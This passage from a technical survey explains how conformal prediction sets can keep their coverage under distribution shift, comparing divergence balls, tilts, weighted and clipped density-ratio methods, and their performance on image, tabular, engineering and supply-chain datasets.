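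A more realistic test used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The test photographs came from cameras in new positions. Aolaritei and colleagues measured coverage for a grid of values of ε and κ. Among the pairs that reached 90% coverage, the smallest sets contained about 7 of the 182 classes. To find such a pair, an analyst would need labelled photographs from the new cameras, which she could instead use to recalibrate. The result still shows that a Lévy–Prokhorov ball can describe a natural shift without making the sets useless.

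Long and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur and fog to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. They calibrated on 1,000 clean images with a 90% target and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000. With Gaussian noise, split conformal prediction's coverage fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the most severe. The researchers set ε = 0.002 (measured directly in the score) and κ = 0.02, so that the method of Aolaritei and colleagues would reach 90% average coverage at the mildest level.

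With the mildest motion blur, that method had 90.7% coverage and a median of 2.5 labels per set, but coverage reached 90% in only 74.5% of the 200 calibration samples. Long and colleagues also propose a version that should reach the target in at least 90% of samples, which raises the quantile level by a further √(ln(10)/2,000), or 3.4 percentage points. It reached the target in every sample, with a median of 6.8 labels per set. Its guarantee held at the two mildest levels of all three corruptions but failed as severity increased, as one would expect with parameters chosen for the mildest level.

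Another version allows for sampling error by adding 0.02 to the threshold instead of raising the level. In 34% of samples, its sets contained all 1,000 labels. The score here is 1 minus the predicted probability of a label, so it can't exceed 1. If the threshold is 0.985, the set contains the labels with a probability of at least 1.5%, and adding 0.02 admits every label. Aolaritei and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability as the score, which has no upper limit. Adding 0.02 to the threshold for that score would lower a probability cut-off of 1.5% only to about 1.47%. With a ball based on distances, the choice of score therefore affects the size of the sets even when both scores rank the labels the same way.

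### Less guessing about the radius

Long and colleagues suggest setting the radius from prior knowledge, extra validation data or trial values. Two other papers try to reduce the need for a guess. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) plan a vehicle's path among moving obstacles whose behaviour depends on something observable, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce scores or trajectories for any given density, calibrate on its synthetic data for the density they currently observe, and put a Lévy–Prokhorov ball around the result. The ball then has to cover only the generator's errors instead of the whole change in traffic, though the analyst still has to say how large those errors may be. In a simulator, their planner had fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a single fixed environment.

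Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled inputs from the new population and set no radius. For a classifier, the true label of a new image is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores among all possible labels. These extremes give an optimistic and a pessimistic distribution for the new scores. Correia and Louizos prove an upper bound on the loss of coverage in terms of the distances from the calibration scores to both distributions, and choose weights for the calibration points that minimize this bound. Because the extremes can be far apart, they also try a narrower pair, with labels drawn from the model's predictions for one distribution and at random for the other. The true distribution usually lies between these two as well, but this is not guaranteed.

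Their bound applies to the change in coverage averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%, so coverage at the target in use can fall by much more. After the clinic's change in age mix, the average change is 7.5 percentage points, but coverage at the 90% target falls by 15 points. A small bound is therefore only indirect evidence that a 90% set still works, and reducing the bound does not restore the guarantee that a ball of known radius would give.

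## Tilts along a direction and density ratios estimated from new inputs

Unlike a divergence ball, an exponential tilt specifies the direction of a shift as well as its size. Its density ratio is

w(x) = exp(a v·x) / E[exp(a v·X)],

where v is the direction, a is the strength, and the denominator makes the average weight 1. If v·x is age and a = 0.05 per year, 80-year-olds become 4.5 times as common relative to 50-year-olds. If v·x is normal with standard deviation σ, the tilt moves its mean by aσ standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged.

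### Nine tilted datasets

Cauchois and colleagues found that plain split conformal prediction often missed its 95% target under exponential tilts along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. They randomly split each of the nine datasets into thirds 50 times. Each time, they fitted a random forest on one third, calibrated on another and reweighted the last with the tilt parameter a between −0.64 and 0.64.

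Cauchois and colleagues repeated the test with a chi-square set of radius ρ = 0.01, roughly the median divergence between the original and tilted inputs over all datasets and tilts. Average coverage was consistently above 95% on five datasets where the plain method had failed: abalone, delta ailerons, kinematics, puma and airfoil. The other four datasets had higher divergences. They mention only ailerons among these four as still reaching the target, which suggests that banking, Boston housing and California housing fell short under at least some tilts.

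The theorem for divergence balls doesn't explain the five successes, because the divergences reported for those datasets (0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65) are all above the radius. For airfoil, where the divergence is 3.65, the theorem would guarantee only about 63% coverage if the scores had shifted as much as the inputs. The chi-square set is an ordinary conformal set with a target of about 97%, and the two extra percentage points were enough on these datasets because the tilts were far from the worst shifts of their size.

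The same value of a can also produce shifts of very different sizes. For normal inputs, the chi-square divergence of a tilt is exp(a²σ²) − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of v·x. At a = 0.64, the divergence is 0.5 if σ = 1 and 4.1 if σ = 2. Tilts are therefore easier to compare across datasets when they are measured in standard deviations of v·x.

### What a halfspace guarantee gives under a tilt

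The weights of a tilt rise steadily along v, so a tilted population is a mixture of halfspaces, and a halfspace guarantee applies to all of them except those with mass below δ. Suppose v·x is standard normal, its mean moves up by half a standard deviation, and coverage is at least 90% in every halfspace along v with mass at least δ = 0.1. Halfspaces with mass below 0.1 make up about 5% of the mixture. Even if the prediction sets missed every outcome in those halfspaces, overall coverage would be at least 0.95 × 90%, or about 85.5%.

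Coverage can't fall that far, because the outermost tenth of the population is itself a protected halfspace. At most a tenth of its outcomes can be misses, and coverage falls most if these misses fill the outermost 1% of the population. The shift increases that 1% to 3.4% of the population and the outermost tenth to 21.7%. The remaining 78.3% can have 10% misses. Total miscoverage is then 3.4% + 7.8% = 11.2%, so the lowest possible coverage is 88.8%. For a mild tilt in a known direction, the halfspace guarantee is therefore nearly as good as one designed for the tilt.

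### One known shift

The smallest possible family contains a single shifted distribution. If the analyst knows its density ratio w, she can use weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced. For a new input x, each calibration point receives the weight

p_i = w(X_i) / [w(X₁) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)],

and the new point receives w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold at x is the smallest calibration score for which the weights of all scores at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. If they never do, the threshold is infinite. Multiplying w by a constant changes nothing, so the analyst needs to know the ratio only up to scale.

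To see why this works, suppose an analyst sees all n + 1 patients without knowing which one is new. If the new patient came from the original distribution, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that patient i is new is proportional to w(X_i), because the likelihood of the data includes the factor w only for the new patient. The new score is therefore a draw from the n + 1 scores with these weights, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

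Suppose 79 of the clinic's 99 calibration patients are younger and 20 are older, and the new population is half and half, so that w is 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older ones. For a new younger patient, the weights add up to 100 before scaling. At most 10 of that total may lie above the threshold, including her own 0.625, which leaves room for three older patients at 2.5 each. The threshold is therefore the fourth-largest error, typically about 16 mmHg, compared with the tenth-largest without weights. The threshold is the same for a new older patient. It is lower than the 18 mmHg required for all mixtures of the two groups, but it is calculated for one mixture. If the share of older patients later rose to 80%, a threshold of 16 mmHg would cover only 84%.

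Tibshirani and colleagues also tested this correction in their airfoil experiment, where a tilt had reduced coverage to 82.2%. With the true weights, coverage averaged 90.8%. They then treated the ratio as unknown and trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the shifted ones. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the new population, the odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) are proportional to the density ratio. Coverage averaged 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests.

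The density ratio is relatively easy to estimate here because there are only five inputs and the shift is a tilt. The log-odds of a tilt are linear in x, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. The random forest's intervals were more variable and sometimes much longer.

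### How many calibration points remain

Weighting makes a few calibration points count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(w(X₁) + … + w(X_n))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(X_n)²),

which is approximately n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the new inputs from the old. In the airfoil test, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only this many calibration points, and the spread of its coverage closely matched that of the weighted method.

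The match depends on where the misses fall. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that in large samples the coverage of the weighted threshold varies between calibration samples with variance

[α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w(X) · 1{Y ∉ C(X)}]] / n.

If misses are unrelated to w, this equals α(1 − α)(1 + χ²)/n, as the effective sample size implies. In the clinic, all the misses are among the older patients, whose weight is 2.5. Coverage therefore has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, the same as with 41 equally weighted patients, even though the effective sample size is 63.

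No better use of the data removes the factor 1 + χ². Pournaderi proves that, for any rule with a single threshold, there is a distribution of scores on which coverage misses the target by order √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n) with constant probability. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) constructs a benchmark on which the best achievable error is of order √((1 + χ²)/n), which weighted conformal prediction attains. In a related benchmark with K separate thresholds, only n/((1 + χ²)K) points are available for each threshold.

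### Certifying one calibration sample

Weighted conformal prediction, like split conformal prediction, has coverage below its target of 1 − α in about half of all calibration samples. A PAC (probably approximately correct) prediction set reaches that target in all but a small share of them, such as 5%.

Pournaderi compares several ways of building such a prediction set when w is known and is at most B, including two from Park and colleagues. The simpler of these two calibrates on the unweighted scores with a miscoverage target of α/B, which is the αδ method with δ = 1/B. The other keeps each calibration point with probability w(X_i)/B. The points kept are an ordinary sample from the new population, so an exact binomial bound applies to them, but only about n/B remain. Coverage also depends on which points happen to be kept: with a 95% target and B = 21, it ranged from 93% to 99% over 300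 repetitions on the same 5,000 points.

Pournaderi's own method keeps every point and raises the level of the weighted quantile by a margin γ. Let q be the true 1 − α quantile of the new scores. If the threshold gives too little coverage, it lies below q, so the calibration scores below q must make up a weighted share of at least 1 − α + γ. Their expected share is about 1 − α. Since q is fixed, a single concentration inequality bounds the probability of this excess. The margin depends mainly on χ² and on the average of w over the α share of the new population where w is largest, and only slightly on B.

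The difference matters when a rare group becomes more common. In one simulation, a subgroup grows from 0.05% to 1% of the population, which gives B = 21. The table shows how much wider the certified sets were than those from ordinary weighted conformal prediction, for a 95% target and 95% confidence.

| Method | 2,000 points | 5,000 points | 20,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage target α/B, no weights | 99% | 88% | 82% |
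| Random subsample of about n/B points | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Weighted quantile at a raised level | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Target raised by the total variation distance, no weights | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The method in the last row does not use the weights. The total variation distance between the two populations is only one percentage point, so the analyst can aim for 96% coverage instead of 95%, with an allowance for sampling error. With up to 5,000 data points, this correction was as good as anything more elaborate. It is useless for larger shifts, such as a tilt that moves a normal input by one standard deviation, where the distance is 38 percentage points.

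Certification widened the sets more on real data. Pournaderi applied tilts with maximum ratios between 7 and 58 to four UCI datasets, with a 90% target. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction missed the target in about half of the calibration samples. The random-subsample method gave the narrowest certified sets after the largest ratios were limited, and these were between 8% (power-plant output) and 51% (abalone) wider.

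### Uncertain weights are a family again

In practice the analyst doesn't know w. If she knows only that it lies between w_lo(x) and w_hi(x) at each x, she has to protect against every ratio in between. Following an idea of Park and colleagues, Pournaderi gives each calibration point its lowest weight if the set covers it and its highest weight if the set misses it, and raises the threshold until the weighted share of missed points is small enough.

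If the clinic expects between 40% and 60% of its new patients to be over 65, the weights are between 2 and 3 for older patients and between 0.5 and 0.75 for younger ones. With unlimited calibration data, the threshold for 90% coverage is 17.2 mmHg, between the 16 mmHg for a known even split and the 18 mmHg for arbitrary mixtures. If exactly 60% of new patients were over 65, the threshold would be 16.7 mmHg. The additional 0.5 mmHg comes from combinations of weights that no mixture of the two age groups can produce.

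A point estimate ŵ gives narrower sets, but its error is unknown. Lei and Candès bound the expected loss of coverage by half the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over the old population. This bound can be very pessimistic, because an error in ŵ matters only if it is related to the scores. In a simulation with five inputs, Pournaderi used a kernel method that estimated the ratio badly, and the bound on the loss was 19 percentage points. Coverage changed by 0.3 points, because most of the error was in directions that had no effect on the scores. Without labels from the new population, an analyst cannot check whether the same is true of her own estimate.

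The bad estimate still made the certified set contain every outcome. The estimate's largest value was 36, although the true ratio never exceeded about 4, and the margin based on this maximum was therefore too large. With logistic regression, which suited this shift, 250 inputs from each population were enough for a finite certified set.

### Clipping the ratio

Large ratios cause trouble even when they are correct, so an obvious remedy is to replace w by min(w, B) for some limit B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, work out what this costs. Clipping removes weight of

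Δ_B = E[max(w(X) − B, 0)] = 1 − E[min(w(X), B)],

where the averages are over the old population. Coverage falls by at most this much, so the analyst raises her target by Δ_B to make up for it. She can estimate Δ_B from unlabelled inputs, since it depends only on the average clipped weight.

For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1 and let w(x) = 1/(2√x). The ratio is unbounded near zero and χ² is infinite, so the effective sample size divided by n goes to zero as n grows. But Δ_B is only 1/(4B). With B = 10, a target of 92.5% is enough for 90% coverage, and no calibration point counts more than ten times as much as an average one. Without weights, the correction would be the total variation distance, which is 25 points and makes a 90% guarantee impossible.

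Tibshirani and colleagues clipped their estimated probabilities after fitting. Wang and Goel instead search only among clipped ratios, choosing the one that minimises the average of ŵ²/2 over old inputs minus the average of ŵ over new inputs. This prevents a few extreme inputs from dominating the fit, and the amount of data their guarantee requires depends on B but not on how large the true ratio gets. The guarantee still assumes that the true ratio is in, or close to, the class of functions searched, and the fitting problem is no longer convex.

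They tested the method on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, using 20 camera locations for calibration and 20 new ones for testing, with a coverage target of 80% and 30 repetitions. Split conformal prediction's average coverage was well below the target. Weighted conformal prediction averaged about 80% with and without clipping, but its coverage varied less between repetitions with clipping. The clipped method's coverage depended on B, and at B = 40 and B = 80 it also fell significantly short of the target. Wang and Goel warn that cross-validation is unreliable for choosing B because the criterion becomes very noisy when large weights are allowed, and they recommend adding a penalty that grows with B.

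Their comparison also included likelihood-ratio regularized quantile regression (Joshi et al., 2025), which does not estimate w separately. It learns a threshold that varies with x, using a penalty that depends on the ratio only through averages over old and new inputs. Its coverage also averaged about 80%, but varied more than the clipped method's.

### Matching the new inputs directly

Kernel mean matching also skips the density ratio as a function and looks for one weight per calibration point. It picks weights between 0 and B so that the weighted calibration inputs resemble the new inputs in the averages of a rich set of smooth functions. The largest remaining difference in any such average is the maximum mean discrepancy. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) bound the coverage error of the resulting sets by a multiple of this discrepancy, plus an approximation error, plus

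(5 + √(½ log(1/η))) / √(effective sample size),

with probability at least 1 − η. The bound expresses the trade-off well, because stronger weights reduce the discrepancy but also the effective sample size. As a number it is of little use. At η = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 1,000, the last term alone is 20 percentage points.

When some new inputs have hardly any counterparts in the calibration data, bounded weights cannot make the calibration data match them. The selective version of the method therefore also chooses which new inputs to keep, though it must keep at least a minimum share, and corrects for the shift only on those. A clinic that starts receiving patients over 90 would get valid prediction sets for its other patients but none for them. On benchmarks of molecular properties, Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that their approach reduced the gap between actual and target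 coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. The guarantee covers only the inputs kept, so a fair comparison has to count the ones left out.

### When new inputs beat a geometric family

If the analyst has unlabelled inputs from the new population and can estimate the density ratio, weighting usually gives better coverage for the same width than slabs or halfspaces, because it does not have to allow for shifts that have not happened. The table compares the two approaches for a normal input whose mean moves along a known direction, with a 90% coverage target.

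| Shift of the mean | Lowest coverage with halfspaces, δ = 0.1 | Effective size of 1,000 calibration points, known ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 88.8% | 779 |
| 1 standard deviation | 84.7% | 368 |
| 2 standard deviations | 60.4% | 18 |

At one standard deviation, weighting is clearly better. Coverage averages at least 90%, and 368 points keep it fairly stable. At two, coverage still averages at least 90%, but largely because some patients get uninformative, infinite intervals. This happens when a new patient's own weight exceeds a ninth of the total weight of the calibration points, as it does for roughly 9% of the new population.

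Small shifts in many features add up to a large shift. If each of 20 independent normal features moves by half a standard deviation, 1 + χ² is e⁵, or about 148, so 1,000 calibration points have an effective sample size of about seven. Cauchois and colleagues thought that reweighting by likelihood ratios was probably impossible in high dimension. The iWildCam results are more encouraging, but reweighting reduces the effective sample size even when the ratios are estimated perfectly.

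Sometimes the analyst can avoid estimating the high-dimensional ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants prediction sets for another hospital's patients, when the two populations differ only in the distribution of one sensitive characteristic. The other hospital need not reveal any patient's value of that characteristic. If the remaining features have the same distribution within each group at both hospitals, the weights depend only on the share of patients in each group. A clinic could likewise correct for a change in its age mix using only the new share of patients over 65, provided that its new patients over 65 resemble its earlier ones.

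An analyst still has to choose a family of shifts if they must fix the prediction sets before any new inputs arrive, or if they expect the population to keep changing.

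## How well the families describe shifts that have occurred

Researchers created most of the shifts described so far by reweighting or corrupting existing data, so they knew what had changed. When a population changes on its own, an analyst usually does not know whether any of the families contains the new distribution. Remade test sets and data from other regions or later periods provide some evidence.

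### Remade image test sets

In 2019 Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, by carefully following the original procedures. The accuracy of published models still fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. Cauchois and colleagues used these test sets in 2020, along with 50,000 handwritten digits that extend MNIST.

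They trained a ResNet-50, a common neural network for images at the time, on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the other 30%. Each label's score was the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. They chose the amount of robustness in three ways, all using halfspaces: random directions (Algorithm 1), a regression of the scores (Algorithm 2), and the classifier variant of Algorithm 2. They repeated everything over 20 random splits.

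Split conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. All three robust versions consistently covered more, with prediction sets that Cauchois and colleagues describe as not substantially larger.

The two failures give a lower limit on the size of the shifts. Misses became 2.4 times as common on CIFAR-10 and twice as common on ImageNet, so by the formula for divergence balls, the chi-square divergence between old and new scores was at least 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for ImageNet. Balls with these radii require an ordinary quantile at the 98.7% level for CIFAR-10 and the 96.3% level for ImageNet. The radii are about ten times the 0.01 that Cauchois and colleagues fixed for their regression datasets, even though the new images strongly resemble the old ones.

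Cauchois and colleagues concede that the structure their methods assume is unlikely to match how the new test sets arose. Recht's team collected new images rather than selecting a halfspace of the old ones. The improvement in coverage does not show that halfspaces describe this shift, because each of the three methods returns a single threshold, and any method that raises the threshold far enough will restore coverage, whatever family of shifts it assumes.

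They also find it notable that all three methods had such similar coverage. In the clinic with 2,048 independent features, random directions raised the threshold by less than a millimetre, and the regression raised it by almost three. The features of real images are strongly correlated, which may have helped the random directions. Noise in the search may also have raised all three thresholds. Like the test with the misspecified model, this one did not include ordinary sets at a higher target for comparison, so the results do not show whether the search for bad halfspaces contributed anything more.

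### How often outcomes change too

Slabs, halfspaces and the other families defined on inputs assume that the distribution of Y given X stays the same. This is often reasonable for images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, point out that people label images by looking at the same image as the model, so the input contains most of what determines the outcome. The assumption is less reasonable for tables of census or medical data, which leave out much more of what determines the outcome.

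One study compared US states, cities and years in five tabular datasets and split the drop in a model's accuracy from one population to another into two parts. It constructed a set of inputs common to both populations and measured accuracy on it twice, once with the old population's outcomes and once with the new population's. Because the inputs are the same both times, the difference in accuracy comes from a change in Y given X. The rest of the drop comes from the change in inputs.

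Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. The change in Y given X accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70% of the pairs. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which this change was the main cause. The table shows some of the shifts that the paper examines more closely.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Part due to Y given X |
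|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

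The researchers constructed the last shift themselves by drawing 80% of the old population from people aged up to about 25 and 80% of the new population from older people. This is the same kind of change as in the clinic's age mix, and separate thresholds for the two age groups would protect against it. Among the natural shifts, only the one over time came mainly from a change in the inputs.

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large drop in accuracy when calculating these percentages, and coverage may respond differently. Still, in most of these cases, a family defined on inputs would have left out most of the cause of the drop.

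Whether a shift counts as a covariate shift also depends on which variables the data contain. When the researchers added people's ability to speak English to the income data, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. No slab or group could have described the difference between the two populations without that variable, because much of the difference becomes a change in the inputs only when it is included. An analyst who suspects a hidden cause may therefore gain more from recording it than from enlarging the family.

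### Evidence from repeated experiments

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the covariate-shift assumption on psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated with the same procedure. They analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they used data from one to construct a 95% prediction interval for the effect estimated at the other. The intervals are for an average rather than one person's outcome, but the assumption is the same.

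Intervals that ignored differences between the sites covered too few of the estimates, and so did intervals that adjusted for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. Adjustment sometimes lowered coverage, because the adjusted intervals underestimated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes by Lu and colleagues, in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

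They then compared the strength of the two kinds of shift. For the covariate shift, they divided the change in each covariate's mean by its standard deviation and took the root mean square across covariates. For the conditional shift, they took the part of the outcome that the covariates do not predict and divided the change in its mean by its standard deviation. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift.

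This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, because a weaker shift can have a larger effect on the average outcome. Suppose the covariates explain 5% of the variance in an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. If the part of the outcome they predict shifts by 0.2 of its standard deviations, the average changes by 0.2 × √0.05 = 0.045. If the unpredicted part shifts by 0.1 of its standard deviations in the same direction, the average changes by 0.1 × √0.95 = 0.097. Reweighting the covariates corrects less than a third of the total change, although the covariate shift is twice as strong as the other shift.

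Comparing the conditional shift with the covariate shift is useful because an analyst can measure the covariate shift before any outcomes arrive. Intervals that assumed the conditional shift was no stronger than the covariate shift had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals. Jin and colleagues explain this with a model in which many small, random disturbances shift the population in no particular direction. These disturbances move all standardised averages by similar amounts, but they move the outcome a little less because part of its variation comes from the random assignment of treatments, which is the same at every site.

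The random-disturbance model suits laboratories that try to copy each other's studies. Jin and colleagues warn that it may fail if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. Such a deliberate change is closer to a slab or a named group than to a random disturbance.

### Reweighting the inputs and guarding the outcomes

If inputs and outcomes both change, an analyst can treat the two changes separately, because only the first is visible in unlabelled data. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, combine weighted conformal prediction with a divergence ball:

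1. Estimate the density ratio w(x) from the new inputs and weight the calibration scores with it.
2. Choose a radius ρ for the change in the distribution of Y at each x.
3. Take the weighted quantile at the raised level g_ρ⁻¹(1 − α), the same level that a divergence ball of radius ρ requires for unweighted scores.

If w is known, coverage does not fall below 1 − α for any change in Y given X within the radius ρ, at least for the KL and chi-square divergences. The method reduces to weighted conformal prediction when ρ = 0, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the inputs do not change.

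In the clinic, suppose the share of patients over 65 rises to half and a new drug also changes the outcomes, by a chi-square divergence of at most 0.01 at each x. To guarantee 90% coverage, the level must be raised to 92.6%. This requires a threshold of 17.0 mmHg in the new mix of patients, compared with 16 mmHg for the change in ages alone. A single ball around the joint distribution needs a radius of 0.58 to contain both changes, which gives a threshold of 18.7 mmHg. Even the smallest ball that contains only the change in ages, measured in the scores, gave 17.6 mmHg. Treating the changes separately gives a lower threshold because the analyst does not have to guard against changes in the age mix that did not happen.

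The threshold of 17.0 mmHg is still slightly conservative, since 16.7 mmHg would be enough. All the younger patients' errors are below 10 mmHg, and a divergence ball excludes errors that never occurred before, so only the older patients' coverage can fall. Ai and Ren report that their method was more robust and more efficient than existing methods in simulations and in three applications to real data. They also find that guarding against joint changes can be overly conservative.

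Estimating the density ratio weakens the guarantee. In weighted conformal prediction, the loss of coverage is at most half the average error in the ratio. Here, that bound is multiplied by the slope of g_ρ at the raised level. With a chi-square ball and a 90% target, this slope is 1.16 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.75 for ρ = 0.1, so protecting against larger changes in the outcomes makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the weights. A second version of the method reduces this problem by also estimating the quantiles of the scores at each x. Its error depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so one good estimate can compensate for a poor one.

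The new inputs give no direct information about ρ. The pattern Jin and colleagues found could suggest a value, but it concerns averages. To allow the average outcome to shift by 0.1 standard deviations, a chi-square ball must have a radius of at least 0.01. The radius may need to be much larger, because extreme outcomes can become more common without any change in the average.

### Engineering data beyond the training range

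*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets under increasingly severe shifts, with a target coverage of 95%. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset.

The researchers created the mild shift by sampling the data with a density ratio proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is a physical variable, such as temperature or ship speed, measured in standard deviations. This is an exponential tilt, so it is a mixture of halfspaces along z. On five of the datasets, it leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged. Average coverage was again misleading, because the worst subgroup's coverage was 5–10 percentage points lower.

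In five of the seven datasets with severe shifts, the new inputs lay outside the old range. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predicted the strength of older concrete, and models trained on a power plant's cooler hours predicted its output in the hottest ones. In the other two datasets, the inputs overlapped but the outcomes changed. One involved aircraft engines with a new type of fault, and the other an air-quality sensor in its first winter.

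The eleven methods that always return a finite interval averaged between 40% and 75% coverage under severe shift, and none was systematically better than the others. Gaussian process intervals, which widen with distance from the training data, could reach full coverage, but only by becoming twice as wide as the range of outcomes.

The twelfth method, a form of weighted conformal prediction, returned infinite intervals for 98% of the points outside the old range. Lawal and colleagues regard this as legitimate, since the calibration data contain no information about those points. No slab, halfspace or group could have helped. The method was less reliable for the few points where it returned finite intervals, covering only 67% of them on the concrete data.

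The air-quality sensor is harder to protect because its inputs showed little sign of a problem. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range of any one input, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide. In such a case, a classifier that compares old and new inputs assigns ordinary weights, and the weighted method returns finite intervals without a valid guarantee. A divergence ball on the outcomes could include this shift only if the analyst had allowed before the winter for a large enough change.

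### One pandemic and eight prediction tasks

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one company-style supply-chain dataset, such as predicting a customer's payment terms or the shipping point for an order. Lee trained each model 50 times with different random seeds on data up to February 2020, calibrated it on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, up to July, and tested it on data from the months after. The target coverage was 90%.

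All eight tasks went through the same period, but the losses of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points:

| Task | Coverage before July 2020 | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms for an item | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

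Lee traces the worst failures to models that depended heavily on one unstable feature. In the models for shipping conditions and sales group, this feature was the sales document number. Only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. The model for an item's delivery terms relied on products and business partners, more than half of which appeared in both.

A family defined on inputs could not have described the worst shifts while the document number was an input. When an input value is new, the old data do not determine the distribution of Y given X, so covariate shift and conditional shift cannot be distinguished in practice. Dropping the document number would at least have made old and new orders comparable. For the delivery terms, reweighting products and partners might have accounted for part of the loss, but the pandemic may also have changed the terms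 the same partners agreed on.

New document numbers probably don't fully explain the losses of coverage. Lee repeated the analysis on data from 2018 and 2019, when the numbers in the test period were presumably also new, and the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the training period was shorter, but it suggests that the pandemic also contributed to the losses.

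Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage, so measuring the size of the shift would not have revealed which models were at risk. This is a problem for divergence balls with a radius based on the inputs. Using only data from before July, Lee instead measured the share of a model's total feature importance that came from its most important feature. This share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss over the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight tasks from other fields. The measure worked much less well for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted trees in the main experiment. It also flagged the sales-office model, which lost almost no coverage.

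### Good average coverage with classes that are never covered

Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* These models classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, without training on the labels. Sharma and Dutta calibrated on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with a 90% coverage target, then tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

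Average coverage fell modestly short, at about 86% for all three models, but coverage was below 70% in 10–12% of the classes and zero in the worst class. Sharma and Dutta's simulation showed that if true coverage were 90% in every class, almost no class with 50 images would fall below 70%, so chance does not explain the low coverage in these classes.

The average hides the low coverage in the worst classes because the models classify most sketches correctly. The set contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was correct, but 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. The worst classes consist mostly of sketches that the model misclassifies.

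A class is a group defined by the outcome, not by the input. For photographs the difference is small, because the image nearly determines the class, so the photographs of one class roughly form a region of input space. That region holds 0.1% of the population, or about 25 calibration images. A search with δ = 0.001 could in principle find the photograph classes with low coverage, the worst of which had about 20%, but with so few images per class it would also find many whose coverage was low by chance.

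A class's coverage on photographs had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with its coverage on sketches, so protecting the classes with low coverage on photographs would mostly have missed those with low coverage on sketches. Sharma and Dutta tested this by giving each class its own threshold. Coverage in the worst class rose to 52–55% on photographs, but the share of classes below 70% on sketches hardly changed. Reweighting could not have helped either, because it only changes how much each photograph counts, and sketches are a different kind of image.

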